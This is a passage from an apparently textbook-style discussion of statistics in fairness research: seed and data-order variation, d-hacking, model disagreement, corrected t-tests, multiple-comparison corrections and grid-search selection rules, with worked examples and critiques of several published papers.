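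The most recent batches had the greatest effect. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of partly trained models) from 50 runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The checkpoints started with very different gaps, but within one epoch (1,070 batches) their gaps were close together. If an epoch in another run had produced a small gap, training on its last batches moved all the checkpoints toward a small gap, while the last batches of an epoch that had produced a large gap moved them toward a large one.

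Longer training didn't help, as the gap was still moving up and down after 3,000 epochs. Larger batches or a lower learning rate made training steadier, but the models learned slowly and performed worse.

### One run as a substitute for many

If the gap mostly depends on the latest shuffle, the model after each epoch of a single run is almost like the final model of a new run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the gap after each of the later epochs instead of training many models. Fifty epochs of one run would replace fifty runs, using about a fiftieth of the computing.

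They compared the gaps from 200 complete runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.712. This p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the distributions are the same, but they describe it as the probability that the distributions are the same. With about 200 values in each sample, the test would detect a difference at the 5% level only if it were about 0.14 or more, so it could have missed a moderate mismatch.

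The shortcut seems good enough for a rough estimate of how much the data order matters, but it can't measure the effect of a new split. It would probably also underestimate the variation when the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training, since the last epochs then barely change the model.

### Data orders that shrink or widen the gap

Ganesh and colleagues also ordered the training data to control the gap. They chose a ratio of high-income to low-income women and filled the last batches of the epoch at that ratio until they ran out of suitable examples. They put the leftover examples at the start. The model still saw exactly the same data.

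An order called EqualOrder used a ratio of 1 to 1. Training an already trained baseline for one epoch in this order reduced its gap to about the level achieved by two established methods, reweighing and a training loss that penalizes violations of equalized odds. Another order, AdvOrder, used a ratio of 1 to 3 and clearly widened the gap, with little change in overall performance. It also widened the gap of models trained with either mitigation method, although the equalized odds loss limited the increase.

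Combining two corrections could overcorrect. Reweighing already gave high-income women more weight, and adding EqualOrder made the model unfair to men.

AdvOrder could be hard to detect because neither the training data nor the stated method would look unusual. Even when nobody manipulates the order of the training data, the order in the last epoch can make an unconstrained baseline look fair or unfair.

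### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found large seed effects when they fine-tuned a language model that transcribes speech, even though every run started from the same trained weights. The seed could only affect the data order and dropout.

Their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups was the word error rate of the worst-served group minus that of the best-served group, divided by the overall rate. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, and they expected compression to matter. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap and compression for 8.3%. The remaining 6.4% was the combined effect of the two or noise, which can't be separated with only one run per combination.

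Compression sometimes had a larger effect than the random seed, explaining 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 combinations of group and measure when the training set was 460 hours, but in only 6 of 30 when it was 960 hours and more varied.

Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data and by 8.57 points on a more diverse collection. Standard accuracy checks, run on the similar recordings, would not have revealed the larger variation. The seed with the best result on the similar recordings had the worst result on the diverse ones.

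A bootstrap confidence interval from a single run reflects uncertainty about the test recordings, but not the variation between training runs. For Black speakers, error rates across the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. In a separate comparison by accent, nearly quadrupling the number of test recordings made the interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed.

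Ginjala and colleagues then retrained four of the models without dropout. The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap fell only to 78% of its earlier value, so data order probably caused most of the variation, as in the smaller networks. They did not fix the order of the GPU's arithmetic, which may have caused some of the remaining variation.

There is still little evidence of this kind for language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares three fine-tuning seeds, but it measures cognitive biases, not gaps between groups. It notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

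### Choosing a favorable seed

A researcher who trains several models and reports the best one can make any method look fairer. Suppose a method's gap averages 8 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and is roughly normally distributed. The smallest gap will average 5.7 points among five seeds, 4.9 among ten and 3.5 among fifty. If the researcher runs an equally good rival method only once, its expected gap is still 8 points.

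Ganesh and colleagues found that the best of many epochs in one run was about as good as the best of equally many separate runs. Anyone who chooses when to stop training by looking at the test results can therefore pick a favorable result without trying many seeds.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this kind of selection discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, whether it is deliberate or accidental. The name is modeled on p-hacking, in which a scientist repeats an analysis until the result is statistically significant. Black, Gillis and Hall vary the split in their experiments, not the seed, and cite Ganesh and colleagues for the effect of data order.

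Four types of model were trained to satisfy demographic parity on ten random splits. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 points compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On its best split, it had a gap of 6.7 points and was the fairest of the four. The same reversal occurred on German Credit, where its gap averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on its best split. The German Credit result is weaker evidence about the models because a test set of 200 people can produce swings of this size by itself. The mortgage test sets had about 550 people, and the average difference was much larger.

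Choosing a seed for fairness can be reasonable. If two seeds give different gaps on the same test people, the two models treat those people differently, and the fairer one may be the better one to use. Black and colleagues agree that choosing among such models can reduce unfairness with little loss of accuracy. The researcher should choose the seed on validation data, as with any other setting, and some of the advantage will usually disappear on the test data. The result describes only that one model, so somebody else who trains the method once should expect the average gap across seeds. A fair comparison also gives every method, including the baseline, the same number of seeds. Black and colleagues recommend documenting every analysis and registering the planned fairness tests in advance.

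### Models that disagree about the same person

A fairness gap can stay small while individual decisions change from one training run to the next. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They split each dataset into training and test sets, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training set, trained one model on each sample, and tested all 101 models on the same people. They repeated this for ten splits on most datasets.

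Models trained on different bootstrap samples differ more than models trained with different seeds would, because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct people in the training set. To isolate the effect of the training data, Cooper and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters and avoided training procedures that process the data in random batches.

Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B models include B0 that predict 0 and B1 that predict 1, then

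self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

The denominator counts all ordered pairs of different models, and 2·B0·B1 counts the pairs that disagree. If 81 of 101 models predict that a defendant will be rearrested and 20 predict the opposite, self-consistency is 1 − 3,240/10,100, or 0.68. A 51-to-50 vote gives 0.495, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so self-consistency can be 1 even when every model is wrong.

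With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly. The disagreement affected white and non-white defendants about equally. On Adult, most cases had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

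Cooper and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble that combines the votes of many models and abstains if self-consistency is too low. They set the minimum at 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. In a second version, called super ensembling, each component is itself an ensemble that predicts by majority vote. These components are more stable than single models, so the system abstains less often.

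How often the simple ensemble abstains depends heavily on the type of model. On COMPAS, it abstained on about 54% of cases with random forests but only 23% with logistic regression.

### Are most benchmarks already close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues found that most benchmarks are close to fair without any mitigation method once researchers account for this variation. On COMPAS, they report false positive rate gaps of only 1.8 to 3 points for their logistic regression ensembles. If they are right, many published methods have been correcting gaps that came from training too few models.

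Part of this closeness comes from the order of averaging. For the individual models, Cooper and colleagues average each group's error rate over all the models and then subtract, so models that favor opposite groups cancel out, just as signed gaps do across splits. Suppose the signed gap averages 2 points across models, with a standard deviation of 5. The gap between the averaged rates is 2 points, but a single model has an absolute gap of 4.3 points on average, and anyone judged by a single model faces that model's gap. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that no individual model need have the averaged gap. They respond that an ensemble is a specific model that people can use, and that it reliably achieves small gaps.

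The ensembles' error rates cover only the people they make predictions about. On Adult, the simple random forest ensemble abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues reply that it would often have been wrong about these people anyway, since its error rate was close to 40% on the cases where it abstained and 8% on the rest. They argue that leaving such cases to another process may be better than deciding them arbitrarily, and report that abstention rates rarely differed much between groups. This is a good argument for abstaining, but it doesn't show that the whole decision process is fair, because that depends on what happens to the people the ensemble abstained on.

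A more serious problem is that the false positive rates in the paper's tables don't match the definition in its text. The text defines the rate in the usual way, as a share of people with a negative outcome. In the tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, which works only if both are shares of the whole group. For random forests on COMPAS, for example, the rates for non-white defendants are 18.0% and 19.0%, and the total is 36.9%.

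The usual rates can be recovered. A group's share of positive outcomes is its positive rate, minus its false positives, plus its false negatives. For non-white defendants this is 48.0 − 18.0 + 19.0, or 49.0%, and for white defendants it is 38.9%. The false positive rates are then 18.0/51.0, or 35%, and 16.0/61.1, or 26%. The same calculation for the ensembles gives this table, with gaps in percentage points:

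| COMPAS, random forests | Individual models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate gap, as printed | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| False positive rate gap, usual definition | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| False negative rate gap, as printed | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| False negative rate gap, usual definition | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| Demographic parity gap | 13.0 | 24.3 | 18.6 |
| Cases without a prediction | none | 54% | 11% |

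The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so its gap is the equal opportunity gap. COMPAS is therefore far from fair by any of the three usual definitions, and averaging over models doesn't change that. The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on the recalculation, and both ensembles made it larger.

Some of the published uncertainty figures are also unreliable. The appendix gives a spread of 0.4 for the 2.0-point gap, which is just the difference between the two groups' standard deviations. In the conference version, Cooper and colleagues give 1.4, the result of the standard formula for independent errors.

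On German Credit, by contrast, the simple ensemble of decision trees looks fair because it approved nearly everyone it didn't abstain on. It abstained on 65% of applicants and approved 99.6% of the remaining women and 97.7% of the remaining men. With rates that high, as with a classifier that refuses everyone, there is little room for a gap between the groups.

Cooper and colleagues name the Adult dataset as one of two exceptions to their conclusion. Their random forests wrongly classified 21.2% of men and 9.0% of women, and super ensembling only reduced this 12.2-point difference to 10.7 points. By the usual definition of the false negative rate, the model missed about 46% of the women and 37% of the men who actually had a high income. The printed rates, which are defined differently, are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, and suggest that the model overlooks men more often.

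The finding that many individual predictions are close to arbitrary doesn't depend on any of these error rates, and it is still a good reason to train more than a few models. But the claim that mitigation is mostly unnecessary doesn't hold for COMPAS.

### Several seeds within each of several splits

If every run uses a new split and a new training seed, the results mix variation from the split with variation from training. Training with several seeds on each of several splits separates the two. The code needs one seed for the split and another for training, because changing a shared seed would change both.

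Here are invented fairness gaps, in percentage points, from four splits with three training seeds each:

| Split | Gaps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7, 9, 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 | 1 |

The average variance within a split is 4, so the seeds produce a standard deviation of about 2 points. The four split means have a variance of 11.3, but some of that comes from the seeds, because each mean averages only three of them. Subtracting the seeds' contribution of 4/3 leaves 10, so the splits produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

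With S splits and R seeds per split, the overall mean has this variance:

split variance / S + seed variance / (S × R)

In the example this is 10/4 + 4/12, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Twelve seeds on a single split would give 3.2 points for the same amount of training. Twelve splits with one seed each would give 1.1. (These figures treat the splits as independent, which is optimistic when they all come from one dataset.)

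For a fixed number of runs, using a new split each time gives a more precise average than repeating seeds on one split, because the training seed can change along with the split. Measuring how much of the variation comes from training requires repeated seeds on the same split. A researcher who wants both can use many splits with one seed each and add a second seed on some of them.

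## How to test a difference between two averages

Suppose a new method's fairness gap averages 6 points over several splits and an older method's averages 8. Different splits would have given different averages, so the researcher has to judge whether the two-point difference could be due to chance. Many papers print a plus-or-minus figure after each average and leave that judgment to the reader.

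### What "plus or minus" can mean

The same five fairness gaps appeared earlier as 5.0 ± 2.2, with a standard deviation, and as 5.0 ± 1.0, with a standard error. A third possibility is a 95% confidence interval:

| Figure | Five runs | Twenty runs with the same spread | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | ± 2.2 | ± 2.2 | how much single runs differ |
| Standard error | ± 1.0 | ± 0.5 | how uncertain the average is |
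| 95% confidence interval | ± 2.8 | ± 1.0 | a range that contains the true average in 95% of such experiments |

The confidence interval is the standard error times a number from the t distribution, which is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for twenty.

Someone who plans to train the method once needs the standard deviation. If they mistake the standard error for it, they will expect the result to vary much less than it does. Mistaking a standard deviation for a standard error makes a precisely measured average look imprecise. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors which of the two their error bars show and what varied between runs. The copy attached to *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* also includes a warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, 2.0 ± 2.6 extends below zero, which is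 impossible for an absolute fairness gap.

Readers often check whether two ranges overlap. What they can conclude depends on which figure the paper printed. Take two methods with equal spread and ten independent runs each, and suppose their ranges just touch:

| Range shown | Distance between the averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ± one standard error | 2.0 standard errors | 0.17 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.5 standard errors | 0.005 |
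| ± one standard deviation | 6.3 standard errors | 0.0003 |

Separate standard-error bars are therefore weak evidence of a difference, while overlapping standard deviations are no evidence against one.

### Comparing methods on the same splits

Even a correct reading of the two ranges ignores useful information if both methods ran on the same splits. Here are invented gaps, in percentage points:

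| Split | Older method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The ranges 8 ± 3.1 and 6 ± 3.2 overlap widely, yet the new method never has the larger gap. Split 4 is difficult for both methods and split 2 is easy for both, and subtracting the results on each split removes most of that shared variation:

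variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two methods' results rise and fall together across splits. Here it is 8.5, so the variance of the difference is 9.5 + 10 − 2 × 8.5 = 2.5, and its standard deviation is about 1.6. If the methods had run on unrelated splits, the covariance would be zero and the standard deviation would be about 4.4. A t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. A paired test gives t = 2.83 (p = 0.047), and an unpaired test gives t = 1.01 (p = 0.34). Both tests treat the five splits as independent, which they aren't.

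Readers cannot calculate the 1.6 from the two averages and their standard deviations, so a paper has to report the spread of the differences or publish the result for each split.

Some researchers produce paired results and then don't use the pairing. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, propose a preprocessing method called CoT, which changes the recorded group of some training examples. They repeat each experiment 20 times and use the repeat number as the seed for a new split, so every method gets the same 20 splits. They then apply the Mann–Whitney test, which Qian and colleagues also used in their study of identical runs. The test ranks all the results from two methods together and checks whether one method's ranks tend to be lower, ignoring which results came from the same split.

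Xiao and colleagues also report Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size. It compares every result of one method with every result of the other, and subtracts the share of losses from the share of wins. They call an effect large when delta is at least 0.428. In the invented example, the new method wins 16 of the 25 comparisons, loses 6 and ties 3, which gives a delta of 0.40. This is just below the threshold for a large effect, although the new method has the smaller gap on four of the five splits and ties on the fifth.

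Missing runs can break the pairing too. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* compares its new method, STABLE, with several other methods, including Shifty, which sometimes finds no solution. The researchers discarded the runs where Shifty failed, up to 5 of 10 at a given setting, so its average may come from easier splits than the others'. It would be safer to compare all the methods on the splits where Shifty succeeded and report separately how often it failed.

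### Why repeated splits are not independent

Suppose a dataset has 900 rows and the researcher trains on 600 and tests on 300. Any two random splits share about 400 training rows and 100 test rows. If the dataset happens to contain many people for whom the new method works well, the method will tend to do well on every split, so the repeats will seem to confirm each other.

Random splits of a given dataset are independent draws from all the possible ways of dividing it, so an ordinary t-test on the splits is valid for comparing two methods' average performance on that dataset. A p-value of 0.03 is decent evidence that the new method would also do better on average over all other splits of these same 900 people. But researchers usually want to know whether it would do better on other people from the same population, and for that question the p-value is too small.

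The size of the error depends on how strongly the results from different splits are related. Let σ² be the variance of the difference on one split, ρ the correlation between the differences on two splits, and J the number of splits. The average difference then has this variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Only the second term shrinks as J grows. The ordinary test leaves out the first term and also underestimates σ², because it uses S², the variance observed between the splits. On average, S² equals σ²(1 − ρ), since luck that all the splits share doesn't make them differ.

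### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. Dividing the true variance of the average by the expected value of S² gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ equals the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_test + n_train), the second term becomes n_test/n_train. The two tests are then:

- ordinary: t = average difference / √(S² × 1/J)
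- corrected: t = average difference / √(S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train))

Both use the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose ten splits, with two thirds of the rows for training and one third for testing, give an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The ordinary standard error is 0.025 × √0.1, or 0.0079, so t is 2.53 and p is about 0.03. The corrected test replaces 1/J with 1/J + n_test/n_train, which here is 0.1 + 0.5. The standard error rises to 0.025 × √0.6, or 0.0194, so t falls to 1.03, p rises to about 0.33, and the difference is no longer significant.

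More splits hardly help:

| Splits | Ordinary t | Corrected t | Smallest difference significant at 5% (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.96 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 1.03 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 8.00 | 1.12 | 0.035 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.13 | 0.035 |

With unlimited splits, 1/J disappears but the standard error is still 0.025 × √0.5, so t can't exceed about 1.13. Going from five splits to ten is worthwhile, but going beyond twenty adds little. More data would help much more. If the standard deviation falls with the square root of the dataset's size, as sampling error does, a difference of 0.02 would become significant with about three times as many people and very many splits, or nearly five times as many people and ten splits.

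The correction gives the right standard error in a simple case, the earlier German Credit example. The fixed classifier's gap had a standard error of 5.4 points on a one-third test part and 3.1 points on all 1,000 applicants. Across repeated splits, the gap would have a standard deviation of only about 4.4 points, because the test parts overlap. Multiplying this by √0.5 gives 3.1 points, the standard error on all applicants.

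The correction is less exact when researchers retrain the classifiers on every split, as they normally do. Setting ρ to the test share accounts for the overlap between test sets but not the overlap between training sets. If the training data strongly affect the result, the true correlation may be higher, and even the corrected test will report false differences too often. Using a new training seed for each split lowers the correlation, because it adds variation that the splits don't share. The p-value of 0.33 is therefore approximate, but probably much more accurate than 0.03.

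The t distribution also suits results that are roughly normal, but absolute fairness gaps close to zero don't follow a roughly normal distribution. The test compares methods trained on two thirds of one dataset, so it doesn't show which method would be better with more training data or in another population.

A large p-value doesn't mean the methods are equal. In the worked example, the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from −0.024 to 0.064, so the new method could be 2.4 points worse or 6.4 points better, and the experiment is too small to tell which.

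*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) reviews alternatives to Nadeau and Bengio's test. Dietterich, who in 1998 warned against t-tests on repeated random splits, recommended splitting the data in half five times, each time training on one half and testing on the other, then swapping them. Bouckaert and Frank later found that procedure unsatisfactory and preferred Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test, which is easy to run with tools such as *PairedCorrectedTTester* in Weka, a free machine learning toolkit.

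### Testing across several datasets

A researcher who claims that a method is better in general needs results from several datasets. Demšar recommends averaging each method's results over the splits, so that each dataset contributes one number per method. The sample size is then the number of datasets, and the overlap between splits no longer matters because the splits are used only to make each average reliable.

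Averaging the differences over datasets is risky, since a two-point improvement may mean different things on loan data and on court data, and one extreme dataset can dominate the average. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses ranks instead. The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs and starting at 1 for the smallest, then adds up the ranks separately for the datasets where the new method did better and those where it did worse. If the methods were equal, the two sums should be similar.

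Demšar compares a decision tree program with and without tuning on 14 datasets. The ranks sum to 93 for tuning and 12 against it. The difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is 21 or less. A sign test, which only counts wins, is weaker. Tuning won on 11 datasets, counting one of two ties. This is significant according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the table is approximate for small numbers, and the exact p-value is 0.057.

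Most fairness papers use too few datasets for either test. If a new method wins on all five datasets it is tested on, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. With three datasets, such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, it is 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six datasets, and they should be independent of one another. Xiao and colleagues use ten tasks, but these come from five datasets with two group attributes each, and two of the five datasets are the 2015 and 2016 editions of the same medical survey.

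Ranking methods by their fairness gap causes a further problem, because a classifier that refuses everybody has no gap and would rank first on every dataset. A rank test on the gap is therefore only informative if the methods have similar accuracy. The test also gives a noisy result from German Credit as much weight as a precise one from millions of census records.

Researchers sometimes count only the datasets on which a difference is significant by itself. Demšar argues against this by imagining one method that beats another on 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those wins but not all of them together.

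### Many tests at once

Even if no method is better than any other, about one test in twenty will give a p-value below 0.05. Demšar gives the example of a paper that compares seven methods in all 21 possible pairs. Such a paper would contain about one false discovery on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%.

Fairness tables involve many tests because they report several outcomes. Comparing a new method with four rivals on three datasets, using accuracy and two fairness measures, takes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests. If the methods did not really differ, about 1.8 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 84% if the tests were independent. But the tests are related, since all the measures come from the same predictions. The expected number of false discoveries is still 1.8, but they tend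 to occur together, so a chance result on one fairness measure can seem to be confirmed by another.

Xiao and colleagues evaluate seven methods (five existing ones and two versions of CoT) with three fairness measures, ten tasks and six types of model. Comparing each method with the unmitigated model would take 7 × 3 × 10 × 6 = 1,260 tests. At the 5% level, about 63 of these would be significant by chance even if no method had any effect. These false positives hardly matter for the main finding, because the optimized version of CoT reduces the three measures by 47% to 58% on average. They matter more for the ranking of the methods, where CoT's reported lead over the best existing ones is about three percentage points.

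The simplest way to correct for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0014. Holm's procedure is less strict and protects equally well against false discoveries. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

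Deciding in advance which comparisons matter often helps more than a cleverer correction. Demšar shows this with four versions of the decision tree program, three of them tuned, on the same 14 datasets. The Friedman test, which extends the idea of ranking to several methods, finds that the versions differ. Three follow-up procedures then give three answers about which ones do:

- Comparing all six pairs finds no significant difference.
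- Comparing only the three tuned versions with the untuned one, with a Bonferroni correction, finds one.
- Making the same three comparisons with Holm's procedure finds two. The p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, and the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050.

A paper that proposes a new method usually needs only to compare that method with the others. With seven methods, this takes 6 tests instead of 21. Choosing one main fairness measure beforehand would reduce the 36 tests to 12. For researchers who need to compare every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* describes more powerful procedures than Demšar's.

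These corrections don't fix p-values that were too small to begin with. If a researcher runs ordinary t-tests on overlapping splits, even the strict Bonferroni threshold can be easy to pass.

### How many repeats recent papers use

Ten repeats for small datasets and five for large ones are still common, as in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, from September 2026. The 20 splits of Xiao and colleagues, whose paper dates from December 2025, are on the generous side. By Nadeau and Bengio's formula, an ordinary paired t-test would overstate t in each of these designs:

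| Design | 1/J + n_test/n_train | Ordinary t is too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 splits, 80% training | 0.20 + 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 splits, 67% training | 0.10 + 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 20 splits, 70% training | 0.05 + 0.43 | 3.1 |
| 100 splits, 90% training | 0.01 + 0.11 | 3.5 |

The third row shows the design Xiao and colleagues used, and the fourth shows that of Agrawal and colleagues. The overstatement grows with the number of splits, so the correction matters most for papers with many repeats. The formula doesn't apply directly to the Mann–Whitney test that Xiao and colleagues used. That test also treats the splits as independent, which overstates the evidence for a difference, but it ignores the pairing, which makes it less sensitive. These errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

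Whether five repeats are enough depends on the size of the difference and how much the results vary. On the census data, the September 2026 paper trains models in California and tests them in 11 other states. Under demographic parity, STABLE has an average gap of 0.052 ± 0.003 over five seeds (mean ± standard deviation) and exponentiated gradient has 0.079 ± 0.004, so five seeds are plenty to separate those two on this data. A postprocessing method has a lower average gap than STABLE, at 0.040 ± 0.021, but its results vary too much for five seeds to show whether it is fairer.

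The same paper chose STABLE's settings for Adult and COMPAS on the validation data from a single split, seed 0, and kept them for all ten seeds. Some people whose data influenced the choice may therefore be in the test parts of other splits. The effect is probably small, since there were few settings to choose from. For the census data, the paper avoided this problem by validating on three separate states.

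Some papers repeat the training without changing the split. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) appear to do this in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, which proposes a method that retrains only the last layers of a neural network. They give one set of sizes for each dataset (33,120 training, 3,000 validation and 9,102 test rows for Adult), train each model ten times with different seeds, and plot the averages without error bars.

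Running ten seeds on one split can rule out lucky initial weights or a lucky data order as the cause of a method's advantage, but it can't show whether the advantage would hold for a different sample of people. Adult's test set has roughly 330 women with a high income, so the sampling error of an equal opportunity gap is nearly 3 points, however many seeds the researcher runs. Some of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same people, but running more seeds can't show how much.

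Two models trained on a single split can be compared directly, person by person. McNemar's test, which Dietterich found suitable when repeated training is impractical, uses only the people whom exactly one of the models classifies correctly. On the medical data, two variants of the method by Du and colleagues have accuracies of 0.839 and 0.842, a difference of about 10 people out of 3,168. The test divides this difference by the square root of the number of people on whom only one model is right. If these were two single models, the result would exceed 1.96 only with at most 26 such people, for example 18 whom only the better model gets right and 8 whom only the other does. Two separately trained networks would probably differ on many more, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points would not be convincing. Even a significant result would apply only to those two trained models, and retraining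 either method could reverse it.

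## How grid search picks one model when there are two goals

A mitigation method with adjustable settings can produce many different models, but a results table usually reports only one. Researchers choose it with a grid search, in which they list a few values for each setting, train a model at every combination and compare the models on validation data. If accuracy is the only goal, they keep the most accurate one. If they also want a small fairness gap, the choice depends on how much accuracy they would give up to reduce the gap, and papers use different rules to decide.

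### A grid search, step by step

The benchmark by Friedler and colleagues includes a preprocessing method by Feldman and colleagues. The method changes each input feature until its distribution is the same in every group, but keeps the order of people within each group. It does not change the outcomes to be predicted. Its fairness-strength parameter is the repair level, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). After a full repair, the woman with the median income among women has the same recorded income as the man with the median income among men.

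The benchmark used these grids for its four methods:

| Method | Parameter | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | repair level | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 (21 values) |
| Calders and Verwer | β | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 (11 values) |
| Kamishima and colleagues | η | 0 to 300, more closely spaced at the low end |
| Zafar and colleagues | c | 0.001 to 1 in 10 logarithmic steps, each roughly double the last |

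A full search also covers the ordinary hyperparameters of the classifier. Combining the 21 repair levels with the 12 settings for logistic regression from Schelter and colleagues gives 252 configurations. The search then works like this:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test parts.
2. Repair the training part at each of the 21 levels.
3. Train logistic regression with each of the 12 settings on each repaired version, which produces 252 models.
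4. Repair the validation part at the matching level and record each model's accuracy and fairness gap on it.
5. Apply a selection rule to these 252 pairs of numbers and keep one configuration.
6. Score that configuration on the test part.

Ten splits require 2,520 models for one method on one dataset. Schelter and colleagues' grid for decision trees has 72 settings, which would raise the total to 15,120. Replacing the single validation part with five-fold cross-validation inside the training data multiplies the work by about five.

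A researcher can save time by first choosing the most accurate of the 12 ordinary settings and then varying only the repair level. This takes 32 models per split, but it can miss good combinations, since the best setting for the original features may not be the best for the repaired ones.

A repair level of 0 leaves the data unchanged, so this grid includes the unconstrained baseline. A researcher who selects for accuracy alone may choose the baseline and report it under the mitigation method's name.

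### Five selection rules

Here are six invented configurations with their validation results:

| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | Fairness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 16.0 |
| B | 84.6 | 11.0 |
| C | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| D | 81.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| F | 83.0 | 9.0 |

Write a for a configuration's accuracy, g for its gap, and a* for the highest accuracy in the grid, which is 85.0. Five common rules pick five different winners:

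| Rule | Definition | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | largest a | A |
| Smallest gap | smallest g | E |
| Smallest gap near the best accuracy | smallest g among those with a ≥ a* − 1 | B |
| Best accuracy under a cap on the gap | largest a among those with g ≤ 5 | D |
| Shortest distance to an ideal point | smallest √((100 − a)² + g²) | C |

F can't win under any of them because C is both more accurate and fairer.

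Friedler and colleagues tuned each method twice, once for accuracy and once for fairness, and reported both results. This shows how accurate and how fair each method can be, but the fairest version may be useless. E, for example, could be a classifier that refuses everybody.

Two of the rules depend on a number the researcher must choose. Allowing a loss of two points of accuracy instead of one changes the winner from B to C, and allowing five changes it to D. Raising the cap on the gap from 5 to 10 points changes the winner from D to C. A strict cap may also rule out every configuration, so the researcher needs a fallback.

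The distance rule also requires a choice, because the winner depends on where the ideal point is. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) discusses two options. One is perfect accuracy with no gap, as in the table, and the other replaces perfect accuracy with the best accuracy any model achieved. If the ideal point is 85.0% accuracy with no gap, D is 6.0 points away and C is 7.6, so D wins instead of C. The paper shows that moving the ideal point toward perfect accuracy generally favors more accurate models. It also recommends putting accuracy and fairness on a common scale before measuring distance. If the researcher divides each by its range in the grid, C wins again, but one very poor configuration can change the range and therefore the winner.

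The rule for selecting a model can determine which method looks best. Han and colleagues compared four bias mitigation methods for predicting a person's profession from an online biography, with 28 professions and four groups defined by gender and economic status. Three were forms of adversarial training, which trains a model so that a second model can't predict a person's group from the first model's internal representation. The fourth, INLP, repeatedly removes information about the group from the numerical representation of the text. Han and colleagues applied seven selection rules to the validation data and scored each chosen model by its distance to the ideal point on the test data, and every method came out best under at least one rule.

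Some of these wins were narrow. One method won with a distance of 41.2, compared with 41.9 for two others, even though the accuracy of some models varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. The choice of rule mattered far more for INLP, whose distance was 41.9 under the best-accuracy rule and 70.2 under the smallest-gap rule. The model selected under the smallest-gap rule had perfect fairness but an accuracy of 29.8%. About 30% of the biographies belong to professors, so this model probably labeled everyone a professor.

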